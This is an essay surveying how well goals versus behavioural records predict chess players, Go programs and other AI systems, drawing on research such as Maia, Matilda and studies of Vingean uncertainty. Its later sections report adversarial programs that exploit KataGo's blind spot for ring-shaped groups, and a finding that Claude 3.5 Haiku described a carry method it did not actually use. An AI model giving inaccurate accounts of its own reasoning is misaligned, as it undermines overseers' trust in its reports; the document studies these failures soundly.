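Maia uses the same kind of neural network as Leela but learns from human games. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained nine networks, each on 12 million games from one rating band, to predict a person's next move.

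| Forecaster | Highest match rate | Rating of the players it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, deepest setting | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia trained on 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia trained on 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia trained on 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

Each network was best at predicting the moves of players rated close to its own band. Even the worst pairing, the 1900 network predicting players rated 1100, was right 46% of the time, which equals the best result of any engine.

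On the completeness measure from the previous section, with random guessing as the baseline and Maia standing in for the best achievable forecast, Stockfish captures about 75% of the possible improvement for players rated 1900, and Leela about 86%. These figures are slightly too high, because better forecasters than Maia came later. But match rates also understate how well the goal predicts moves, because an engine's top choice is a forecast that leaves no room for error, whereas a forecaster who expected mistakes would spread some probability over the other good moves.

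Maia's forecasts became 5 to 10 points worse when it searched ahead before choosing, and 3 points better when it was shown the previous twelve half-moves. Apart from a few rules about castling, repetition and pawn captures, the best move in a position doesn't depend on how the position arose, so knowing the earlier moves shouldn't improve a forecast based only on the goal. The 3-point improvement suggests that people's choices also depend on something else, such as a plan they are already following.

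### Do engines catch up on stronger players?

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also extended the test sets to players rated up to 2500. The Maia networks did worse the further the players were above the networks' training bands. The best engines narrowed the gap, but the 1900 network was still 5 points ahead of the best engine.

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced the nine networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. They report match rates for three groups of players:

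| Players' rating | Stockfish, deepest setting | Best Leela version | Maia trained on 1100 | Maia trained on 1900 | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1600 | 36.9% | 40.5% | 51.5% | 48.5% | 51.7% |
| 1600 to 2000 | 39.8% | 44.5% | 49.1% | 52.3% | 54.2% |
| Over 2000 | 44.6% | 48.7% | 45.9% | 53.2% | 53.9% |

Stockfish trails Maia-2 by 15 points at predicting the moves of the weakest group of players, and by 9 points for the strongest. But for players rated over 2000, Leela, which also forecasts from the goal, is nearly 3 points better than the Maia network trained on players rated 1100. A behavioural model trained on players of a very different strength can therefore predict worse than the goal does, even when a model trained on similar players predicts better.

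### Two strong engines that choose different moves

McIlroy-Young and colleagues converted Stockfish's scores into chances of winning and sorted positions by the gap between the best move and the second best. Every model matched more human moves as this gap widened, as expected if near-optimal players can differ where the gap is small. Many wide-gap positions are also easy, such as those where a player only has to recapture a piece. But Maia's lead over Leela stayed roughly constant at all gaps. The lead should have shrunk if the goal alone predicted people's moves when one move is clearly best, so people seem to miss some of those moves in ways that Maia has learned to expect. Maia was also ahead of Leela on nearly every grade of human move, from the best to serious blunders.

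The strongest version of Leela and the deepest version of Stockfish in the study chose the same move in only 47% of positions. This limits how well anyone can predict their moves from the goal and the engines' strength alone. A forecaster who names one move for both engines can be right about both only where they agree, and about at most one of them in the other 53% of positions. The forecaster's average success over the two engines therefore can't exceed 0.47 + 0.53/2, or 73.5%, however well the forecaster plays chess.

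Some of the disagreement must come from positions with several equally good moves, and some from mistakes by either engine, since a search fifteen half-moves deep is well short of perfect play. The agreement rates don't show how much each cause contributes. Leela agreed more often with the Maia network trained on players rated 1900 (63%) than with Stockfish, although Stockfish is much closer to it in strength. Leela and Maia share a network design, which may affect agreement more than similar skill does. Leela and Stockfish would each still beat almost any human, so the goal predicts the result of such a game far better than it predicts the moves.

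### Endgames with known answers

An engine's score is only an estimate, so a move that looks like a mistake may be harmless. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, avoided this problem by studying positions with at most six pieces. Computers have solved all of these by working backwards from finished games, so the outcome of each under perfect play is known. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn one into a loss. Their data covered 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet server and 880,000 by strong tournament players.

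Their main measure of difficulty is the share of legal moves that are blunders, which is also the chance that a random mover would go wrong. They found that a simple formula roughly fits how often people do. If a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, and a share b of the legal moves are blunders, the chance of a blunder is

b / (c − (c − 1)b).

The best fit was a c of about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players, which gives these rates:

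| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

This goal-based forecast allows for mistakes without describing how people think. Like the soft-optimal policy, it uses the goal, the options and one number for competence, but it treats all blunders as equally bad.

Anderson and colleagues then asked whether skill, time or difficulty best predicts a blunder. They took 600,000 amateur decisions, half of them blunders, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The players' ratings alone gave 55% accuracy, and the time left on the clock gave 53%. Measures of the position's difficulty gave 75%, and adding rating and time did not improve this. The share of available moves that were blunders gave 73% on its own. In a similar test, 720 visitors to chess forums had to say which of two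 players had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the model.

How often players blundered depended more on the difficulty of the position than on their skill, even when skill differed enormously. Raising the share of possible moves that were blunders by 20 percentage points increased the error rate more than lowering the player's rating from 1800 to 1200. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often when 90% of possible moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did when 30% were. This is close to what Simon would predict, because the task accounts for most of the variation in behaviour. Skill still matters, because a small advantage on each move adds up over a game, so a player rated 1800 almost always beats one rated 1200.

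When the researchers looked at one position at a time, difficulty could no longer help predict blunders, and ratings became more useful. In the 25 positions with the most blunders, predictions were 62% accurate using rating alone and 54% accurate using time alone.

In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones, which doesn't fit the formula. The examples were winning positions in which the worst possible result was a draw, so the stronger players had no reason to give up the win deliberately. A model with a single number for competence can't produce this pattern, because in such a model more competence always means fewer mistakes. An explanation would need some fact about how stronger players approach those positions, perhaps that they use a rule of thumb that usually works but fails there. Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open.

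### Better records of human play

Later models have predicted people's moves more accurately. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built Allie, which treats a game as a sequence of moves in the way a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. They trained it on 91 million games. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, built Maia-3, a network that represents the board as 64 squares and adapts to how the pieces move. The models' match rates on 884,049 positions from games with a few minutes per player were:

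| Model | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Maia (the network nearest the player's rating) | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Such match rates shouldn't approach 100%, because, as Tang and colleagues point out, even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) also objects that match rates ignore the natural variability of human choices, since they check only a model's first guess. A forecast that gives each possible move a probability avoids this problem. Tang and colleagues report that Maia-2's uncertainty about the next move was, on average, like that of a choice among 4.1 equally likely moves, compared with 4.7 for the best of the original Maia networks. These are log scores of about −1.4 and −1.5 nats. Guessing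 at random among 20 moves would score −3.0.

The new models also confirm that earlier moves help predict the next one. Tang and colleagues left earlier moves out of Maia-2 because they assumed the effect was small. Monroe and colleagues found that accuracy rose substantially when they gave their network the previous seven positions, but did not rise further when they gave it 31.

Predictions improve further if the forecaster knows who is playing. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes a way to adapt Maia-2 to an individual player from only 20 games, which raised accuracy by about 1.9 points.

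### Adding the goal to the record

If the goal predicts strong players better than weak ones, an engine's evaluations should improve a behavioural model most for the strongest players. Allie's results fit this. Its search looks further ahead where it predicts a person would think longer, and this increased the match rate only for players rated 2300 and above. Search made a much larger difference to how well Allie played. Against opponents rated 2500, Allie performed at about 2140 without search and about 2530 with it. A network that usually picks the same move as an expert can still be far weaker than the expert, because a few moves decide many games.

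*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) tested the combination more directly. Stockfish evaluates the 16 moves to which Maia-3 gives the highest probabilities, and a small network uses the evaluations to adjust those probabilities. The middle column below shows how much this reduced the average log loss on later games. The right-hand column comes from a smaller experiment that trained two networks on the same data but gave only one of them the evaluations.

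| Players' rating | Reduction in log loss against Maia-3 | Reduction due to the engine in the smaller experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 2500 to 2600 | 0.5% | |
| 2600 to 2700 | 0.6% | |
| 2700 to 2800 | 0.6% | |
| 2800 to 2900 | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| 2900 to 3000 | 12% | 5.1% |
| Over 3000 | 22% | 9.6% |

The apparent threshold at 2800 is partly a product of the method. Carlson ran Stockfish on all the positions from players above 2800, but below that only on positions from slower games, which made up less than 3% of the positions between 2700 and 2800. The model had almost no engine evaluations to use in that band, so the small gains there don't show that the goal is unhelpful below 2800. The rise across the top three bands is better evidence, because the engine evaluated every position in them.

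Stockfish helped most, by 41%, where Maia-3's top prediction was a tactical mistake that the player avoided. Replacing Stockfish with the current version of Leela gave nearly the same benefit up to a rating of 3000 and a smaller one above it. Most of the benefit came from information about which moves were good, and either engine could supply it.

I see two reasons not to conclude from the engine's advantage at 3000 that the goal has become the better predictor. The first is that few people play at that level, and Carlson notes that Maia-3's use of ratings becomes unreliable above about 2600. Part of the engine's advantage may therefore come from the lack of data on such players, as in the earlier comparison between a goal and a behavioural model with few observations. The second reason is cheating. Openly automated accounts and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules produced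 76 to 98% of the raw data above 3000. Carlson removed them, which left 105 players, but any undetected engine users among them would make the group look more predictable from the goal than it is.

Carlson's results for the board game Go partly address the second worry. Adding a search made no difference to forecasts of strong amateurs' moves, but it reduced the log loss for professionals by 1.8% in games from 2014 and 2015 and by 2.2% in games from 2025. The earlier professionals could hardly have copied superhuman programs, which did not exist for most of 2014 and 2015. The Go models learned from far fewer decisions than the chess models, so the exact percentages mean little.

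Carlson also gave the chess model a short list of numbers for each player to capture personal style. Below 2500, this helped more the weaker the player was, from 0.3% for those just below 2500 to 1.4% for those between 1000 and 1250. This fits Simon's argument, because players who fall further short of the best moves have more room to differ in how they do so. But the benefit rose again, to between 1.1% and 1.5%, for players above 2900. Carlson thinks some of that reflects differences in strength that Maia-3 can't register.

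### What Maia leaves out

Maia is a behavioural model that has learned which moves people make in which positions, and its calculations need not resemble a player's thoughts. In work they call preliminary, Monroe and colleagues found features inside Maia-3 that respond to familiar tactics, such as an attack on two pieces at once. This work concerns how Maia-3 predicts moves, and separate evidence would be needed to show that players choose their moves in the same way.

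The chess results show that a large record of behaviour predicts most players' moves better than their goal does, but not that an account of their thinking would. Maia also doesn't explain why players err. If it gives a losing move a 30% probability, a player who chooses that move might have overlooked a reply, misjudged the resulting position or followed a habit, and each explanation would lead to a different forecast if the position changed slightly. Like any behavioural model, Maia would also need a new record if the rules of chess changed.

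Some models do represent part of the player's thinking. Allie predicts how long a person will think about each move, and its predictions correlate with the real times at 0.70. It also resigns in 86% of the positions where the human resigned, and almost never where the human played on. But Allie learned both behaviours from game records too, so it predicts the length of a person's thinking without modelling its content.

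Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*, come closer to modelling the strategies players follow. They took strategies from a chess textbook, such as controlling the centre, castling early and not moving the queen too soon, and wrote a small program to track the progress of each one. A simple statistical model then predicts the next move from the state of these programs rather than from the whole board. They claim a 25% improvement over Maia for intermediate players in the opening.

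That figure needs caution because their model learns to label each possible move as played or not played, from data balanced between the two labels, which is easier than naming one move out of 20 or more. Players are also most likely to follow a textbook in the openings. Their approach is still closer to a mechanistic forecast than Maia is, because it rests on a testable claim about what players attend to. Researchers could test that claim by asking players to think aloud, or by teaching a group different strategies and checking whether the forecasts change to match.

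## Can we predict a system that is better than we are at its task?

The chess forecasters could consult Stockfish, which plays better than any of the people whose moves they were forecasting. Someone forecasting Stockfish's own moves without an engine knows the goal just as well, but has to guess which move best serves it and will often guess wrong.

The novelist Vernor Vinge met the same problem when he tried to write about a person with artificially heightened intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covered AI safety, names the problem after Vinge and explains it with Deep Blue. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't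 predict every move. But they knew from how it searched that it was trying to win, so they could predict the result better than the moves.

### The result and the next move

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argues that a weak chess player who believes Kasparov is better than some lesser grandmaster would still guess the same next move for both, the one that looks best to the weak player. The belief changes only the player's forecast of who will win. Yudkowsky compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he expects to arrive, even without knowing where the drive began. He only has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the roads.

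According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, as a chess program gets stronger we become surer that it will win and less sure of its next move. Chess ratings bear out the claim about winning. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points, which is 99% for a lead of 800 points and 99.9% for 1,200. This depends on the opponent, however. As a reader of Arbital's *Deep Blue* points out, Kasparov won their 1996 match 4–2, and lost only the rematch in 1997. Deep Blue's programmers could be almost certain that it would beat them, but not that it would beat him.

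A forecaster who looks for the best move predicts beginners badly, because beginners often play something else, and predicts players better as their skill approaches the forecaster's own. More skill should make moves harder to predict only beyond that point. The Maia network trained on players rated 1100 is similarly less accurate on stronger players, though it imitates people instead of looking for the best move. It still matched nearly half the moves of players rated above 2000.

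Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns the Deep Blue argument into a proof by contradiction. A person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions and would be equally intelligent, but a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person. This rules out only forecasts that are right about essentially every decision, and Yampolskiy accepts that forecasts can do better than chance. A predictor can be partly right and still be much less skilled than the system or person it predicts. For example, the chess model Allie predicts people's moves well, but without search it plays much worse than experts.

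A reader of Arbital's article objected that a person with enough paper could predict every Deep Blue move by doing its calculations by hand. Nozick's Martians would use the same method, an exact copy, and the objection defeats the argument as a claim about what is possible in principle. But the article restricts its claim to forecasters "without machine aid", and the claim is most convincing when they also have limited time.

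### The same odds for each move, different odds for the game

A forecaster who can't name Deep Blue's next move can still give each legal move a probability. Arbital describes a second program, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using those probabilities. In any position, the forecaster gives the same probabilities for both programs' next moves. Yet the forecaster expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a much better chance against RandomBlue.

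Suppose a program has to choose between two moves. The forecaster thinks that move A wins 70% of the time and move B 50%. The figure for B is an average, because there is a 10% chance that B contains a trick the forecaster can't see. B wins 95% of the time with the trick and 45% without it. Deep Blue will play B if the trick is there and A otherwise, so the forecaster gives B a probability of 10%. RandomBlue also plays B 10% of the time, whether or not the trick is there.

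If Deep Blue plays B, the forecaster should raise Deep Blue's chance of winning from 72.5% to 95%. If RandomBlue plays B, RandomBlue's chance falls from 68% to 50%, assuming both programs play equally well afterwards. An unexpected move by a stronger player suggests that the forecaster misjudged the position, whereas an unexpected move by a random player is probably bad. The probabilities of individual moves don't capture this difference because the forecaster can't calculate what each move leads to.

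Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that much simpler things also have predictable results and unpredictable steps. A pinball ends up in the hole at the bottom whatever it hits on the way. A comment on *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later repost, notes that nobody can predict any one coin toss, but the share of heads over many tosses will be close to half. One reader answered that we can work out where the pinball will end up from the probability of every bounce, but the probability of each of Kasparov's moves doesn't tell us that he will win. RandomBlue illustrates the same difference.

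The thermostat is a better objection, because it shows that a predictable result reached by unpredictable steps is no evidence of superior ability. We can forecast a room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The thermostat controls the heating to produce that temperature, as Kasparov chooses moves to produce a win, yet it is not more intelligent than we are. We can't predict its actions because we lack information about the surroundings, which a weather forecast would help to supply, whereas we can see the whole board and still can't work out Deep Blue's move.

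### Near enough for whom?

A system is efficient relative to an observer if the observer cannot systematically predict its errors. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* applies this idea separately to estimates and to plans.

Epistemic efficiency concerns a system's estimates. Even a superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. But if it is epistemically efficient relative to us, we can't predict that its estimate will be 10% too high, because it could use the same reasoning to correct the estimate. Prices of heavily traded shares are the closest familiar example. They can be badly wrong, but according to Arbital, nobody can reliably predict 10% changes in the share prices of the largest American companies a month ahead.

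An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to an observer if it achieves at least as much, by its own standards, as it would with the best plan the observer can think of. The standard example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose someone claims that it will follow a plan that would yield a million paperclips, but we can think of one that would yield two million. We should expect it to reject the first plan. If it follows that plan anyway, either our alternative has a flaw or the plan is better than we thought. We can't conclude that it will follow our alternative, because it may know a plan that yields three million.

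If an agent is efficient relative to an observer, its regret is no larger than that of the observer's best plan. The faulty route planner chose an 11-minute back road when the motorway took 10 minutes. A visitor whose best idea takes 14 minutes can't improve on that, so on this trip the planner is efficient relative to the visitor, but not relative to a taxi driver who knows about the motorway. Its regret is one minute in both cases. For some forecasts, then, an agent may be close enough to optimal if the observer making the forecast can't identify its error.

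Prediction also depends on the observer's tools. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares a chess engine from 1985 with one from 2015. The older engine might lose to a fairly strong amateur, who could notice that it moved its queen too often. An ordinary player can't find such a flaw in the newer engine "without machine assistance", and should explain an odd pawn move by supposing it helps the engine win. Someone with a stronger engine could still look for mistakes in the newer engine's play.

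That explanation rules out too much when several moves are equally good. An engine might choose a pawn move whenever one is among the best, and an ordinary player with a record of its games could notice the habit and use it to predict its moves. Efficiency excludes only predictable errors, so the choice between equally good moves can still be predictable. This is one reason a behavioural model can beat a goal-based forecast, even when the forecaster can't find mistakes in the system's play.

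*Vingean agency*, a LessWrong post, describes how the best way to predict an agent depends on what the observer knows. In its example, Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. If he knows she wants cheese and sees her turn left, he concludes that there is probably cheese on the left. He doesn't need to track her beliefs separately from his own. If Bob came to understand more than Alice, he could predict her steps directly and would no longer need to treat her purely as a pursuer of cheese, though doing so might still save effort. The post gives the example of ants, which we can treat as simply finding the food in a house even if we know how they do it.

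To be efficient relative to Bob, Alice has to be better informed than he is as well as cleverer, because, as a commenter points out, an intelligent agent can lack evidence that the observer has. For example, a perfect route planner with yesterday's map is not efficient relative to a pedestrian who saw a bridge close this morning.

### What the forecast leaves open

If a system is efficient relative to a forecaster, the forecaster can rule out plans as well as predict results. Suppose a weak chess player judges that 20 of a program's 30 legal moves give away a piece for nothing. Spreading the probability evenly over the other ten moves instead of all 30 reduces the average log loss from 3.40 nats to 2.30, provided the program never plays one of the 20. The forecaster should still keep a little probability on those moves, because one of them may be a sacrifice.

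A forecaster can't compare a plan with others without being able to recognise it. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, imagines people of the 11th century who want to cool a house. They might understand a plan to run river water over its surfaces, but they wouldn't understand a sketch of an air conditioner, because they lack the facts that explain why it works. If they trusted the builder's ability, they could predict that the house would be cool, but not what machine would cool it. A novice facing a chess program is in a better position, knowing that the program can't physically upset the board. Yudkowsky adds that a system can surprise us without being better than we are, if it searches among possibilities that people find hard to handle.

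We can also predict a system's result and still know little about its side effects. The prediction that we will reach the airport is equally true whether the friend drives carefully or runs red lights. Yampolskiy argues that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world and that most of them are unsafe. But which paths the system would prefer matters more than how many are unsafe, and that depends on whether its goal penalizes the harm.

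Some limits on a system's behaviour hold whatever it prefers. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who suggests excluding futures that the laws of physics forbid, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expects economic rationality to make some behaviour of competing superintelligences predictable. Designers can sometimes set narrower limits by proving properties of a program. Our inability to foresee individual decisions doesn't imply Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. Without knowing which route a route planner will return for a given trip, programmers can prove that it always returns the fastest one, or that it never uses a road marked as closed. It is much harder to list every harmful side effect that such a proof should exclude.

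### How much ability does the forecast need?

Arbital's contributors wrote that no instrumentally efficient agents were known outside very limited domains such as noughts and crosses, where people can also play perfectly. They didn't think every apparent mistake was actually a good move, even for chess programs far stronger than any person. Companies are further from efficiency. A company's share price often rises when it dismisses a chief executive whose mistakes investors had recognised for years. The mistakes continued because investors couldn't profit by correcting them.

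One commenter thought that few arguments about superintelligence rest on efficiency, and that neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI changes sharply when a system becomes better than people in every way. A respondent defended efficiency as a plausible result of enough cognitive power, and as a short answer to anyone who predicts that a powerful AI will adopt a plan that a person could improve on. But the respondent conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires.

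The commenter is right about forecasts of results. A chess player rated 800 points above us will almost certainly beat us, even if we can spot an occasional mistake in their play. Efficiency matters more when we want to rule out a particular plan because a better one exists. General superiority isn't enough for that, since a system that is better than us overall might still choose the worse plan.

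Both kinds of forecast require the right goal, however skilled the system is. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that a system is pursuing a certain result. Ignoring the chance that the result comes about by accident, the forecaster should expect it with a probability of 45% if the system achieves its goals half the time, and about 90% if it achieves them 99.9% of the time. More skill cannot raise the probability above 90%. Arbital's contributors suggest inferring a system's goal from the results it has brought about before, but the CoinRun agent's record in training fitted several goals, and more skill would not have made it pursue the coin.

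We can predict some things about a system even when we are unsure of its goal. Arbital gives the example of finding an alien machine with superconducting cables. Without knowing what the power is for, we could guess that the cables carry it efficiently, because efficient power would serve many goals. This guess is only about the machine's parts, and doesn't let us predict what the aliens will do with the machine.

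AI systems have become much more capable since these articles appeared, but greater capability doesn't by itself make a system efficient. Go programs that play better than any human have since lost to weak opponents who exploited a blind spot, so a system can be superhuman overall and still make errors that people can learn to predict. Progress also gives forecasters better tools. In Carlson's 2026 experiments, Stockfish's evaluations improved forecasts of the strongest players' moves, and a forecaster can use such evaluations without being a strong player. A system can therefore be efficient relative to unaided people while people using newer engines can still find its mistakes.

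Efficiency is harder to check outside games, where there is often no stronger system to show whether a strange decision was a mistake. One could ask people to name a better plan in advance and then try both. Even if 100 such attempts all failed, people might still be able to improve on about 3% of the system's decisions.

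## Where does mechanism show through in AI systems that perform well?

In Simon's example, a bridge reveals the strength of its materials only when it is overloaded. AI systems that perform well also fail in situations that are easy but unlike anything in their training. Studies of programs that play Go, give taxi directions, add numbers and decode ciphers have found failures from both overload and unfamiliarity. The errors in decoding ciphers also show that a system's mistakes can reveal an objective other than the task itself.

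### A ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are called its liberties, and the group is captured when it has none left. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself and is normally far stronger than any human player.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program purely to beat KataGo. It learned by playing a fixed copy of KataGo, and could query KataGo's network for its move in any position but had no access to the network's weights. The first version won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the researchers gave KataGo a rule against early passing, that attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games,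 so they trained another.

The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Although the attacker loses to amateurs, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to play much better than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, a search that takes over an hour on a good home computer.

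A forecaster who knew only KataGo's goal and its strength might have given it a 99% chance of beating such a player. Against this attacker, that forecast has an average log loss of 4.48 nats per game, compared with 0.69 for a 50% forecast. KataGo's own win estimate wouldn't have helped, because it usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before KataGo lost the ring.

People can use the same attack. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without computer assistance, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. People who know about the ring can predict KataGo's mistake, so KataGo is not efficient relative to them.

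KataGo's creator, David Wu, proposed an explanation for why it misjudges ring-shaped groups in a comment on the LessWrong post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network passes information between neighbouring points, one step at a time. A simple way to count a group's liberties is for each stone to add its own to the total arriving from one side and pass the sum to the other. This works for a line of stones or a branching group, but in a ring the total can come round again and count the same liberties twice, so a ring with four liberties might appear to have eight and look safe. A correct method would have to track which stones it had already counted. Wu guessed that such rings arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, too few for training to favour the more complicated method. He was over 70% confident that this explanation was broadly right, partly because editing a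 position to break the ring made the mistake disappear.

### Attempts to repair the programs

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the trick was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network searching only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move.

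In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence again after more training, and also tested two others. They trained an attacker against each defended program. In the games below, the defended programs searched 65,536 positions per move.

| Defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo in May 2024, after training on many ring positions | 56% |
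| A version of KataGo that trained in nine alternating rounds with an attacker | 42% |
| A new program built on a transformer | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against attacks the programs had trained on, but the new attackers still won by using rings of different sizes with different stones inside. People found these variations no harder to handle than the original rings. Another attacker used a new trick that led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. It won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

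The transformer result counts against part of Wu's explanation. A transformer can relate any two points on the board directly, so passing counts between neighbours can't be the whole cause. Wu had said he didn't know whether a transformer would do better. His point about rarity may still hold. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training contributes, since a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions.

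Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with a network that mixes the two designs. It reduced the probability that the attack would work from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 existing games and did not try training a new attacker against their network, the test the other defences failed.

These results date from 2024, and a newer KataGo may well resist all the attackers described here. But earlier versions also resisted known attackers and then lost to new ones. Scientific American quotes Wu as saying that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

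### Taxi directions

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to give directions in Manhattan without showing them a map. Each training example listed a ride's start, its destination and the compass direction of every move, and the transformers learned to predict the next move. The street network had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 links. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after small random changes to the distances, and a third from random walks.

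Nearly all the moves the transformers predicted were legal, meaning that a street led in that direction. The first transformer found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips, so a forecaster who expected it to take the shortest legal route would have been right almost every time.

Legal moves are weak evidence that a network has learned the map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board.

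Without detours, 99% of the shortest-route transformer's routes were valid. When 1% of its moves were replaced with random legal moves that always left a way to the destination, the share fell to 69%. With detours at 10% of moves, it fell to 8%. The first drop is about what we would expect if one detour ruined nearly every ride it affected, since the training rides averaged about 38 moves and 32% of rides of that length would include at least one detour.

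The transformer trained on random wandering was much more robust. It produced valid routes at least 97% of the time until random detours replaced more than half its moves. But two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same continuations, and the network met this standard only half the time. The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that the network was very far from having learned the street map.

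Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same network and came to a different conclusion, that it had a good map. They found a pattern of activity for each intersection, and could use these patterns to tell where the taxi was with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. To check that the network used the patterns, they replaced the pattern for the taxi's real position with the pattern for another intersection next to the destination. For 94% of intersections, the network then usually chose the move that would have been right from there. Its activity also correctly showed where a move would lead about 89% of the time.

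The network made illegal moves mainly because it lost track of the taxi's position. It represents thousands of intersections as patterns in a small part of its activity, so the patterns overlap. When the pattern for the true position is weak, another can become stronger, and the network then acts as if the taxi were somewhere else. The true pattern was especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. This situation arose at 0.1% of steps in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the test rides. Artificially strengthening the true pattern raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%.

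An observer would have missed most of these errors, even over a long ride. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar patterns, so when the network briefly confused two intersections, its next move was usually still legal.

The false streets in the reconstructed map therefore misled Vafa and colleagues about this network, much as someone could mistake a route planner's faulty search for an outdated map. Their conclusion is better supported for the two transformers trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections inside the first and 17% inside the second.

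The wandering network often took indirect routes, overshot its destination and looped back, because it had learned to continue random rides. A prediction that it would head straight there would also have been wrong. Beckmann and colleagues found a single internal direction that controlled how much it wandered, and by adjusting it they could make the network wander more or take close to the shortest route.

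### Adding two numbers

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, one path in the network estimates the answer while another works out the last digit from 6 and 9. If the estimate is about 92, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95, which is correct.

Other models seem to combine partial answers in related ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, a spring-shaped curve, and proposed that the models add by rotating positions on it, as the small clock-face networks add angles. *A geometric calculator*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, describes a module that works out several remainders of the answer at once. For 6 + 8, it finds the remainders when the answer is divided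 by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4.

The model gives the same answer whether it uses parallel paths or carries the one, so "It will say 95" is a correct forecast either way, as we would expect from Simon's argument. But when the Anthropic researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens, instead of the parallel paths it had used. A forecaster who expected it to describe its own working accurately would have been wrong. The researchers suggested that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but develops its own way of calculating separately.

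We can predict the size of the system's errors from the parallel method, but not from its goal. If the estimate for 36 + 59 were 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85 instead of 95. Mistakes in the estimate should therefore tend to produce answers that are off by exactly ten, while mistakes in the last-digit path should usually produce answers that are off by only a few.

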